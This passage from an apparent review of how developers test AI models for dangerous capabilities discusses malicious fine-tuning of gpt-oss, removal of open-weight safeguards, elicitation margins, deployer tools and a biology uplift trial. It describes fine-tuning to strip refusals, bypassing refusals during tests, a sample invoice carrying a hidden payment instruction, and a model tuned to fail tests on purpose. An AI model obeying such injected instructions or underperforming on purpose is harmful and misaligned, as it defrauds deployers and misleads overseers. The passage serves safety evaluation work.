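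Most users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a professional team has published an altered copy, ordinary users can download and run it. Protections can also weaken by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

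A refusal rate for an open-weight model therefore applies only to unaltered copies. Before publishing the weights, a developer has to estimate what altered copies could do, and can no longer argue that the model is safe because it reliably refuses.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues made this estimate by malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They chose biology and cybersecurity, two of the three fields in OpenAI's safety framework. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and unlikely to reach it with a little more training. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

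The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and each success makes similar behaviour more likely. It taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. For biology, the model also practised on specialist material with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles with a browser and a command line. Wallace and colleagues then tested it on unseen, harder puzzles at a professional level.

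They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to look up) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
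| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (the questions on creating a biological threat) | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (explaining why an experiment failed) | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
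| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The retrained model was very good at written questions but was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training was for that task.

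In cybersecurity, retraining barely helped, and the small gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on another model's successful attempts and having it choose the best of several next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles at least once would take 367 attempts per puzzle.

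OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### "Weaker than o3"

OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level of its safety framework in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. If that judgment is right and gpt-oss is weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, then gpt-oss should also be below High.

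The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker is fairly good. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, so refusals can't have held its scores down. They also trained gpt-oss specially for the comparison, and it still scored lower on most of the tests. The exceptions are the tacit knowledge test, on which gpt-oss scored one point higher, and SecureBio's set, on which the two were about equal. "No stronger than o3 overall" is therefore a safer description for biology.

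The study takes as given OpenAI's earlier assessment that o3 was below High. OpenAI defines High by what novices could achieve with a model's help, whereas most of the biology tests are harmless questions about steps that might hold an attacker up. If OpenAI was wrong about how much a model that scores like o3 could help a novice, the comparison gives no reassurance about gpt-oss, though gpt-oss might still be safe. The label "below High" also doesn't show how far below the threshold o3 was. It may not have been far below, because OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss.

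Suppose someone is 90% confident that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and 90% confident that o3 is below High. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong could be as high as 20%, so the argument guarantees only 80% confidence that gpt-oss is below High. To guarantee 99%, the two chances of error would have to add up to no more than 1%.

### "Little better than existing open models"

This claim is comparative, so it doesn't depend on an upper bound on what gpt-oss can do. If attackers can already download a model that is almost as useful to them, gpt-oss gives them little extra help, however dangerous both models may be.

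The evidence for it also seems stronger. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's lead. But even the original gpt-oss scored significantly higher than all three on TroubleshootingBench. The claim also assumes that methods nobody has tried yet would improve the other models about as much as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores may differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

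A more serious problem arises when successive developers rely on the same comparison. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer correctly calls the difference small. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative change.

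The open models available for comparison have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports scores on a general index of ability of 24 for gpt-oss-120b and 41 for Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The index doesn't measure danger, but a developer that now claims its model adds little to existing open models is comparing it with much more capable ones than OpenAI did in 2025.

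### Could later attackers do better?

OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, which few criminals could match. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart require only that testers be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and OpenAI was probably better at this than most attackers. The weak hacking results are also more convincing because several different methods failed to improve them.

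But attackers have no deadline, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's best performance. Their specialist training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved results by dividing work between several agents. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management and tool use, so a better scaffold might correct some of them.

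Attackers might also train the model on the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out, though the evidence suggests this wouldn't help quickly. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction, did no better on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues still list such further training as a possible source of improvement.

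Tse and colleagues argue that simulating an attacker's modifications gives a tighter upper bound than ordinary tests do. This holds only if attackers do no better than the testers. If attackers can do better, a successful retraining only raises the lower bound, and the "worst case" in the study's title refers to the most harmful capability OpenAI managed to produce. That result may be a reasonable guide to what amateurs could do soon after the release, but it is a weaker guide to what a wealthy government could do. It also becomes less reliable over time, because the weights remain available while training methods and scaffolds improve.

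### Testing of open models since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Only the developer of gpt-oss had reported testing how its model behaved after deliberate tampering. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They caution that the other companies may have run such tests without mentioning them.

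That finding is now out of date. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reported that the company had tested Inkling with "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities", as well as tests run internally and by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considers it important, but not sufficient, to find that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities, and it also examined whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

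In recent guidance, Tse and colleagues say worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before a model's weights are published. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do, and would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose GLM-4.5 was among the ten models in the survey. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends testing models after adversarial fine-tuning before release.

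Methods for testing models after such changes are still poor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls misuse testing in general "methodologically immature" and often opaque. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for tampering tests, and the results can depend heavily on the training data and settings testers choose. A safeguard that withstands one kind of modification may fail against another. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that they withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers tested these safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

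Removing dangerous material from the data before training has worked better in some experiments, though not in OpenAI's. Even where it worked, a model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answer. A test without such documents would have underestimated what a user could get from the model.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, and Z.AI then widened access and offered the model online. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If a developer finds a dangerous ability while a model is available only online, it can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

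## Can a test stand in for users and deployers who are not yet known?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what people will be able to do with it, without knowing who those people are. It has its own staff or contractors test the model and assumes that nobody outside will get much more out of it. That assumption covers several unknowns, and a test that addresses one well may not address the others at all.

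### Five unknowns

Users differ in skill, money and patience. A school pupil, a professional criminal and an intelligence agency may all use the same online service, and its developer often can't tell them apart.

It is just as hard to foresee what they will try. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites people who hold very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken the effects of safety training. It notes that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when the contract forbids it. A developer that tests only the uses its terms of service permit falls short of that standard.

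Deployers, the people and organisations that build a model into a product or process, decide which tools and systems the model can use. A model that only answered questions during its developer's tests may later run programs or send emails for a customer.

People also invent new methods after a model's release. *Auto-Enhance*, a proposal for a benchmark, suggests that if somebody found a technique that helped agents as much as step-by-step reasoning helped chatbots, open-weight models that are already public, such as Meta's Llama 3, might become reasonably competent agents. Scaffolds have already become significantly more complex since Davidson and colleagues reviewed them in 2023, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. They now include written guidance for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and rounds of summarising and self-criticism.

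Finally, the developer doesn't know how many people will try to get dangerous answers from the model. Suppose one person in 100,000 would find a prompt that works. A team of 100 testers of ordinary skill has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a prompt, while a million users are almost certain to find one. If each tester is 100 times as likely to succeed as an ordinary person, the team's chance is still only about 10%. Most of the million users mean no harm, but one of them may publish the prompt, and someone who does mean harm can then copy it.

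### A test team in place of the attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a way to reason about attackers whom testers can't observe. The testers have a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as those attackers, try to elicit the harmful performance. If the team fails, and the real attackers are no better at elicitation, then the attackers should fail too.

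The testers only have to compare two groups of people, as in Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse. Here they compare the groups' labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

The argument holds only while neither the model nor its environment changes. A better scaffold or training method changes the environment even if the developer leaves the model alone. Redwood suggests that developers can forecast such improvements and watch for them. To watch for them, a developer treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which little changes, and repeats the tests as methods advance. The developer can then notice if the model has become dangerous and respond, provided the model has stayed secure on the developer's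 own servers.

Even if a developer repeats its tests, somebody may publish a powerful new scaffold the day after one of them, and attackers can use it until the developer tests again. The testing team also needs resources to match its skill, because a hundred experts with a small token budget are a poor substitute for one amateur who will spend a few hundred dollars on a single attempt.

A professional test team can best stand in for a lone amateur attacker, whom it can easily outmatch in skill and time. The amateur will also benefit from other people's discoveries, but Redwood argues that the team can read the same publications and so keep its lead. That argument covers only published methods, so it doesn't rule out that a jailbreak shared in a private chat group may reach the amateur but not the testers.

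A team of experienced hackers may also get past a step at which an amateur would give up, so the team's success doesn't show that an amateur would succeed. Overestimating what amateurs can do is acceptable when the aim is to rule something out, because the error is on the cautious side. But it makes the team's results a poor guide to how likely an amateur attack is.

A well-funded group, though, may be more capable than the testers, since a government may have secret methods that a hundred contractors might not match. Testers could still make a narrower claim, for instance that a team of a given size, with a given budget and three months to work, couldn't produce the harm. Readers could then judge which attackers that covers.

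A test team can't stand in for the open-source community as a whole. Redwood accepts that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and that no test team is more competent than all the people who modify and share open models. But it argues that the community is the source of the methods lone attackers borrow, not the attacker itself, so a team that keeps up with those methods can still stand in for the attackers. This works for a model on the developer's servers, but less well once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer act on what a later test finds.

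### Leaving room for later improvement

In its guidelines for eliciting abilities, METR (2024) aims to measure what a model could do with plausible further enhancement, rather than what it does as it stands, because people may later modify the model or find better prompts and tools for it. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if testers actively try to bring that ability out.

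The testers don't have to carry out every possible improvement themselves. They first give the model basic training as an agent and the best scaffold and tools available. They practise on one set of tasks, measure on another, and sort the failures that remain into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (easy to fix and unrelated to ability) | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, carry on from that point, or count the attempt as a success |
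| Real (no obvious fix) | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but count it as a failure in the final test |
| Trade-off (a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others) | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try a fix on the practice tasks and count any failures that remain |

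In the invented network test, a refusal to take over the backup server would be a spurious failure. The testers might get the model past the refusal and let it continue. If it then made an error about how the backup software worked, they would record that as a real failure.

METR acknowledges that testers can get this sorting wrong. If they treat a real failure as spurious, they will overestimate the model, and if they miss an easy fix, they will underestimate it. When it published the guidelines, METR had not run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as it expected.

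At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough that the model's real abilities won't significantly exceed their projection. Unlike most claims about a model's limits, these can be checked later. METR recommends having another team try to do better and comparing the projection with what agents actually achieve.

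METR's companion protocol shows where the margin enters the decision. METR (2024) sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the last, starting with tasks that take a person one to four minutes. It adds up the model's average success rates at every level to get a total L, and converts this into a length of task in hours:

H = 4^L / 60.

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an L of about 3.3 and an H of about 1.7 hours. (METR calculates its current 50% time horizon differently.) The developer then adjusts the score for what might happen after its decision, such as a certain number of months of further elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the adjustment has to allow for fine-tuning that others might do.

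### How large a margin?

METR (2024) also tried to estimate the size of this adjustment. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple scaffold, the original model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the result to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

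METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. METR's more recent *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports this conclusion. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the specialised coding scaffolds that their developers had built, and neither model did better there than in METR's default scaffolds.

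A margin of ten or twenty percentage points may still be too small, because METR lists several reasons why its 2024 estimate could be too low. It couldn't train GPT-4 with full access to the weights, it left out some obvious techniques, and its tasks weren't especially dangerous. Developers have usually worked less on dangerous tasks than on everyday ones, so dangerous tasks may have more easy improvements left to find. GPT-4 also stopped improving before it reached METR's limit of 500,000 tokens, whereas recent models can benefit from far larger budgets. Much larger gains are also on record, such as GPT-4 Turbo's in Project Naptime on memory flaws.

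So the right margin depends on the task and the model, and nobody has a reliable formula for it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel attempted a forecast based on the compute-equivalent gains in Davidson and colleagues' review, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

### A margin that runs out

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can manage hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. At release, its new model manages two-hour tasks. The testers expect a year of better methods to triple this at most, to six hours, which is still below the threshold. The developer releases the model online and never changes its weights. Outside the company, things move faster than the testers expected:

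| Time since release | What changes | Length of task the model manages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | | 2 hours |
| 3 months | Somebody publishes a better scaffold (× 1.5) | 3 hours |
| 6 months | Cheaper tokens allow much larger budgets (× 2) | 6 hours |
| 12 months | Users find a way to divide tasks among several copies of the model (× 1.5) | 9 hours |

The margin was sufficient on the day of release. But the improvement that the testers had expected over a year happened in six months, and after a year the same model was over the threshold.

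A developer that repeats its tests only once a year finds this out too late, but one that tests every six months measures six hours at the halfway point. Even at the original rate of a threefold improvement per year, another half-year would multiply that result by √3, or about 1.7, to more than ten hours. The developer therefore has a reason to act before the model becomes dangerous, for example by limiting token budgets or strengthening its filters. It also now knows that its margin was too small and should use a larger one for its next model.

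Frequent testing allows a smaller margin, because the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test and during the time it takes to respond. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover improvements for as long as people keep using the model.

### What deployers connect the model to

A deployment can stop being fixed without anyone inventing anything, because a deployer may simply give the model a new tool. A timetable of repeated tests could miss this for months. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research tie the check to the change itself, and recommend that auditors examine any decision that expands a system's affordances, including

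- making it available to more people or connecting it to more of the wider world
- giving it new tools, interfaces or scaffolds
- letting it learn from live interactions during training
- loosening its guardrails.

The audit would include a risk assessment and capability tests. Developers would widen access in stages, starting for instance with trusted researchers, and would need a new audit before each stage. The system would also need new tests after any change to its system prompt or to a database it uses. Auditors can check a fixed database once, but would have to keep checking one that grows while the system is running.

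Suppose two companies pay for access to the same model. One uses it in a program that reads invoices and writes summaries for an accountant, and the other in a program that reads invoices, sends emails and pays bills. The developer's test results apply to both, since the model is the same. A fraudster sends each company an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. If the model follows such instructions, the first company gets a misleading summary, which the accountant may notice, while the second may lose the money before anyone checks.

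A year later, the first company lets its program pay small bills too. Nobody has retrained the model, and its developer may not hear about the change. Under Sharkey and colleagues' proposal, the decision to allow payments would trigger an audit. The company could limit the added risk by requiring the accountant to approve each payment, similar to their suggestion that an agent should need a person's permission to use money.

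A test of a model applies to some products more than others. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) observes that a video model which customers use directly is almost the same thing as the product, while a financial analysis agent can be very different from the model inside it. Safeguards can make two products differ as much as tools do. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS describes Anthropic's Fable, released in June 2026, as supposedly a Mythos-level model with guardrails. When its writers tried Fable on security work, they quickly ran into those guardrails. They had no direct access to Mythos, so they couldn't compare the two.

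Auditing every expansion is difficult mainly because there are so many. A popular model may have thousands of deployers, and each may add tools every few weeks. Sharkey and colleagues want audits to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances, which would exempt trivial changes, but somebody still has to decide which changes are trivial. The Knight Institute would have deployers assess the risks of their own use cases but not systemic risks. This division seems sensible, since an accounting firm, for example, knows what its program can pay for but cannot judge whether the underlying model could help somebody attack a power grid.

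A developer could also apply Redwood's substitution to products by testing the model with all the tools that customers are allowed to connect, and requiring a further audit only when a deployer wants to add others. The tests would need several set-ups, because a more elaborate scaffold doesn't always bring out more ability. In METR's GPT-4 study, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent, although all three used the same model. The developer would also have to know what its customers are building, which it can't when they run their own copies of the weights.

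### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that most of these problems come from looking for safety in the model alone. With a few exceptions, they say, questions about safety can't be answered that way, because safety depends on where and how people use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the malicious page it links to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, somebody spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. A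 would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask.

The user doesn't have to get past any safeguard here, so this problem differs from jailbreaking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, also starts from the observation that a request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A system that responds based only on the content will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. Wybitul proposes verifying users' credentials, such as their employer, to supply part of the missing context, and releasing answers in sensitive fields only to users with the right credentials.

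Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anybody does with them. They think tests by simulated attackers can give early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do, but can't show whether a particular model is safe from misuse, because any model can be misused. They therefore want testers to build stronger attack tools than they do now, and to use the results to improve defences outside the model, such as email scanners. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that discovered a serious misuse it couldn't prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

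In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that the essay makes some important points but also some incorrect ones. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property, in that intervening on the model is sometimes reasonable. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and he thinks choosing where to intervene takes skill. He considers blanket statements that rule out either model-level measures or the others unhelpful.

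*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, gives examples of both kinds. Developers can control what is in the training data, alter the model's weights or internal workings, and place guardrails around its inputs, outputs and actions. The paper argues for combining these layers because each has its own ways of failing when used alone.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "property". Narayanan and Kapoor deny that one can tell from a model alone whether it is safe, while O'Keefe claims that changing the model can sometimes improve safety. Both claims can be true, just as better brakes make a car safer even though nobody can tell from the brakes alone whether a given journey will be safe. On either view, good results from a model tested alone don't establish that a product built on it is safe. On O'Keefe's view, such tests can also help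 developers decide whether to change the model and check whether the change worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples all involve abilities that the model already has. Context matters much less when a model lacks an ability altogether. A chess program can't help write phishing emails, whoever deploys it, so in that respect its safety is a property of the program. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer that misuse is always possible is convincing for general tasks such as writing emails, but less convincing for rare and difficult tasks, where a model may add nothing to what an attacker can already do. Tests of a model alone can support the conclusion that it adds nothing, but only to the extent that the testers have matched the feared attackers and allowed for methods developed later.

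Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe mainly about where developers and governments should put most of their effort. They say that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside the model, while he declines to set a general rule. His position seems better, because the answer differs from one harm to another. Email scanners protect people from phishing whether or not an AI model wrote the message, and a model that refused to write emails would be useless to people writing legitimate ones. Refusing detailed help with dangerous pathogens would inconvenience far fewer people, and there may be no later safeguard, like an email scanner, to stop the harm. For harms between these extremes, testers could give an attacking team the model with and without a proposed change and measure how much the change reduces what the team achieves.

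## Does success on a test mean that harm can be achieved outside it?

Refusals, small token budgets and poor scaffolds all make a model look less capable than it is. A test can also make a model look more capable of harm than it is. Suppose a model copied the payroll file from the invented company network on every attempt. A criminal who used the model against a real company would still have to get into the network, avoid the staff who defend it and turn the file into money. The score is no evidence of whether the criminal could do any of these things.

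### From a score to a task

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from educational testing for working out what a score supports. A score implies a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, so they list the assumptions behind each conclusion and look for evidence for and against them. They write mainly about programs that make predictions, such as image classifiers, but three of their steps carry over to the payroll test:

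| Step | Conclusion about the invented test | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would succeed about as often on more networks of the same kind | The model had not seen the test before, the networks are a fair sample of that kind, and there were enough attempts |
| Extrapolation | It would succeed about as often on mock networks that other testers build | Results hold up when the networks and the scoring change |
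| Conceptualisation | It is that good at stealing files from company networks | The mock networks contain what matters in the real task, cover its variety, and have a sensible measure of success |

"Extrapolation" here is narrower than usual and means only using results on one test to predict results on others. Predicting performance on the task itself is the third step, which depends more on an argument about what the task involves than on further scores.

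Evidence from image classification suggests that test scores can overstate performance outside the test. ImageNet is a large set of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. When other researchers built a new set by the original procedure, the classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a reasonable guide to which classifier is better but a poor guide to how often it will be right elsewhere. If the same is true of hacking tests, they can show that one model is a better hacker than another, but not how often either would succeed against a real company.

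Even a sound conclusion about the task covers only that task. Stealing a file is one part of a crime, and the other parts may be harder.

### A pathway with five steps

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill that does not do this is not dangerous by this definition.

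Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a company. He has to choose a poorly protected company, obtain a login, copy confidential files, take control of the backups before the staff react, and collect the ransom without getting caught. He is good at the first three steps and bad at the last two. If his chances at each step, given that he has managed the earlier ones, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, his chance of completing all five is

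0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.029, or about 3%.

What a model adds depends on the step it helps with:

| Effect of the model | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| No help | 2.9% |
| Copying files becomes certain (0.9 to 1) | 3.2% |
| The first three steps all become certain | 4.0% |
| Taking the backups becomes much easier (0.2 to 0.8) | 11.7% |
| Both weak steps become much easier (0.2 to 0.8) | 46.7% |

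Multiplying the chance of success at one step multiplies the overall chance by the same factor. Copying files can improve by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while taking the backups can improve by a factor of up to five. A test in which the model copied files flawlessly would look alarming, but that skill would help this criminal very little. The weakest step also limits his overall chance. While his chance of collecting the ransom stays at 20%, his overall chance can't exceed 20%, however good the model is at everything else.

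The same help raises the chance of success more for someone who has fewer weak steps. An established gang might have a 0.9 chance of collecting the ransom but still struggle with backups, which would give it a 13% chance overall. If the model raises the gang's chance with the backups to 0.8, the gang's overall chance rises to 52%. Both the gang and the lone criminal become four times as likely to succeed, but the gang gains 39 percentage points and the criminal only nine.

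Musheno describes this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and a ladder is everything an actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. AI can add missing rungs, but different actors are missing different rungs. For example, in work from August 2026, researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CSIS considers this a new capability, but one that depended on expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory work. It may strengthen a laboratory that already has these, but it does much less for a novice who has none of them.

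The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes one route and one attempt, whereas a criminal who fails at one company can try the next. A model might also reveal a route that avoids the weak step, and testing its help with the five steps would then miss the danger. Still, the example gives testers a reason to find out which steps are hard, and for whom, before deciding what a high score means.

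### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of the Forum, an industry body for AI developers, look for dangerous capabilities. It distinguishes three kinds of assessment that examine different parts of a pathway to harm.

| Kind | What testers do | Part of the pathway they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Compare the new model's scores with those of a model already judged acceptable | None directly, since the earlier judgment has to cover it |
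| Bottleneck assessment | Test an ability that experts think is missing and necessary | One weak step |
| Threat simulation assessment | Have people or models carry out a safe imitation of a large part of the pathway | Several steps in sequence |

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 was largely a relative assessment. If the older model really was safe, this kind of assessment needs only the ranking of the two models to hold outside the test, and the ImageNet results offer some support for relying on that. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can score lower on general tests and still have a new ability, such as operating a computer, that changes what an attacker could do. It recommends asking experts whether such an ability removes a constraint on attackers.

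A bottleneck assessment of the extortion pathway might test only whether the model helps with backups. If it doesn't, the criminal's chance of success stays at or below 20%. That may be reassuring enough for a small theft, but not for an attack that could kill thousands, where even 1% would be far too high. The experts may also have chosen the wrong step to test. Attackers can combine two models that each fail alone, for instance one good at ideas and one good at practical details. Developers sometimes compare novices who use the model with experts, and if the novices do much worse, they take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

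Threat simulations are the closest tests to real misuse and need the fewest assumptions about which step is hard. Their designers still remove some obstacles by choosing the goal and providing the laboratory and materials. A weak result may be due to too few participants rather than a harmless model. The simulations are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess AI models in general, not for every release.

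### Novices in a laboratory

The largest such simulation in biology ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet only, with AI tools blocked. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

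The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no laboratory instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

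Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, which was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models considerably reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

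The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was larger and statistically significant. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

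After seeing how few people completed the main sequence, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that people are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a model (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. Because this analysis was unplanned, it deserves less weight than the planned result. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading of the evidence as a whole.

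Several observations help explain why the models did not help more. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials, and a novice may not be able to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better in the cell task.

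### What the trial leaves open

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the main sequence. The observed rates were much lower, and the researchers calculate that at those rates a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

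The trial included no experts. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies. Like the gang in the extortion example, an expert might also have only one weak step left. But an expert may already know most of what a model can explain. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

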